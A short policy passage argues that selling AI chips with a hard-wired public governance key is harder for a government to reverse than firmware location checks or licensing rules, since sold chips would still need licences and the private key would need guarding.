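Research and prototypes leave a government free to decide against a governance key, but selling chips with a wired-in public key partly removes that freedom. If the government later decided that the key was a mistake, the chips already sold would still need licences to run, and it would have to keep guarding the matching private key until owners replaced those chips. A location check or a licensing rule in firmware would be easier to abandon.
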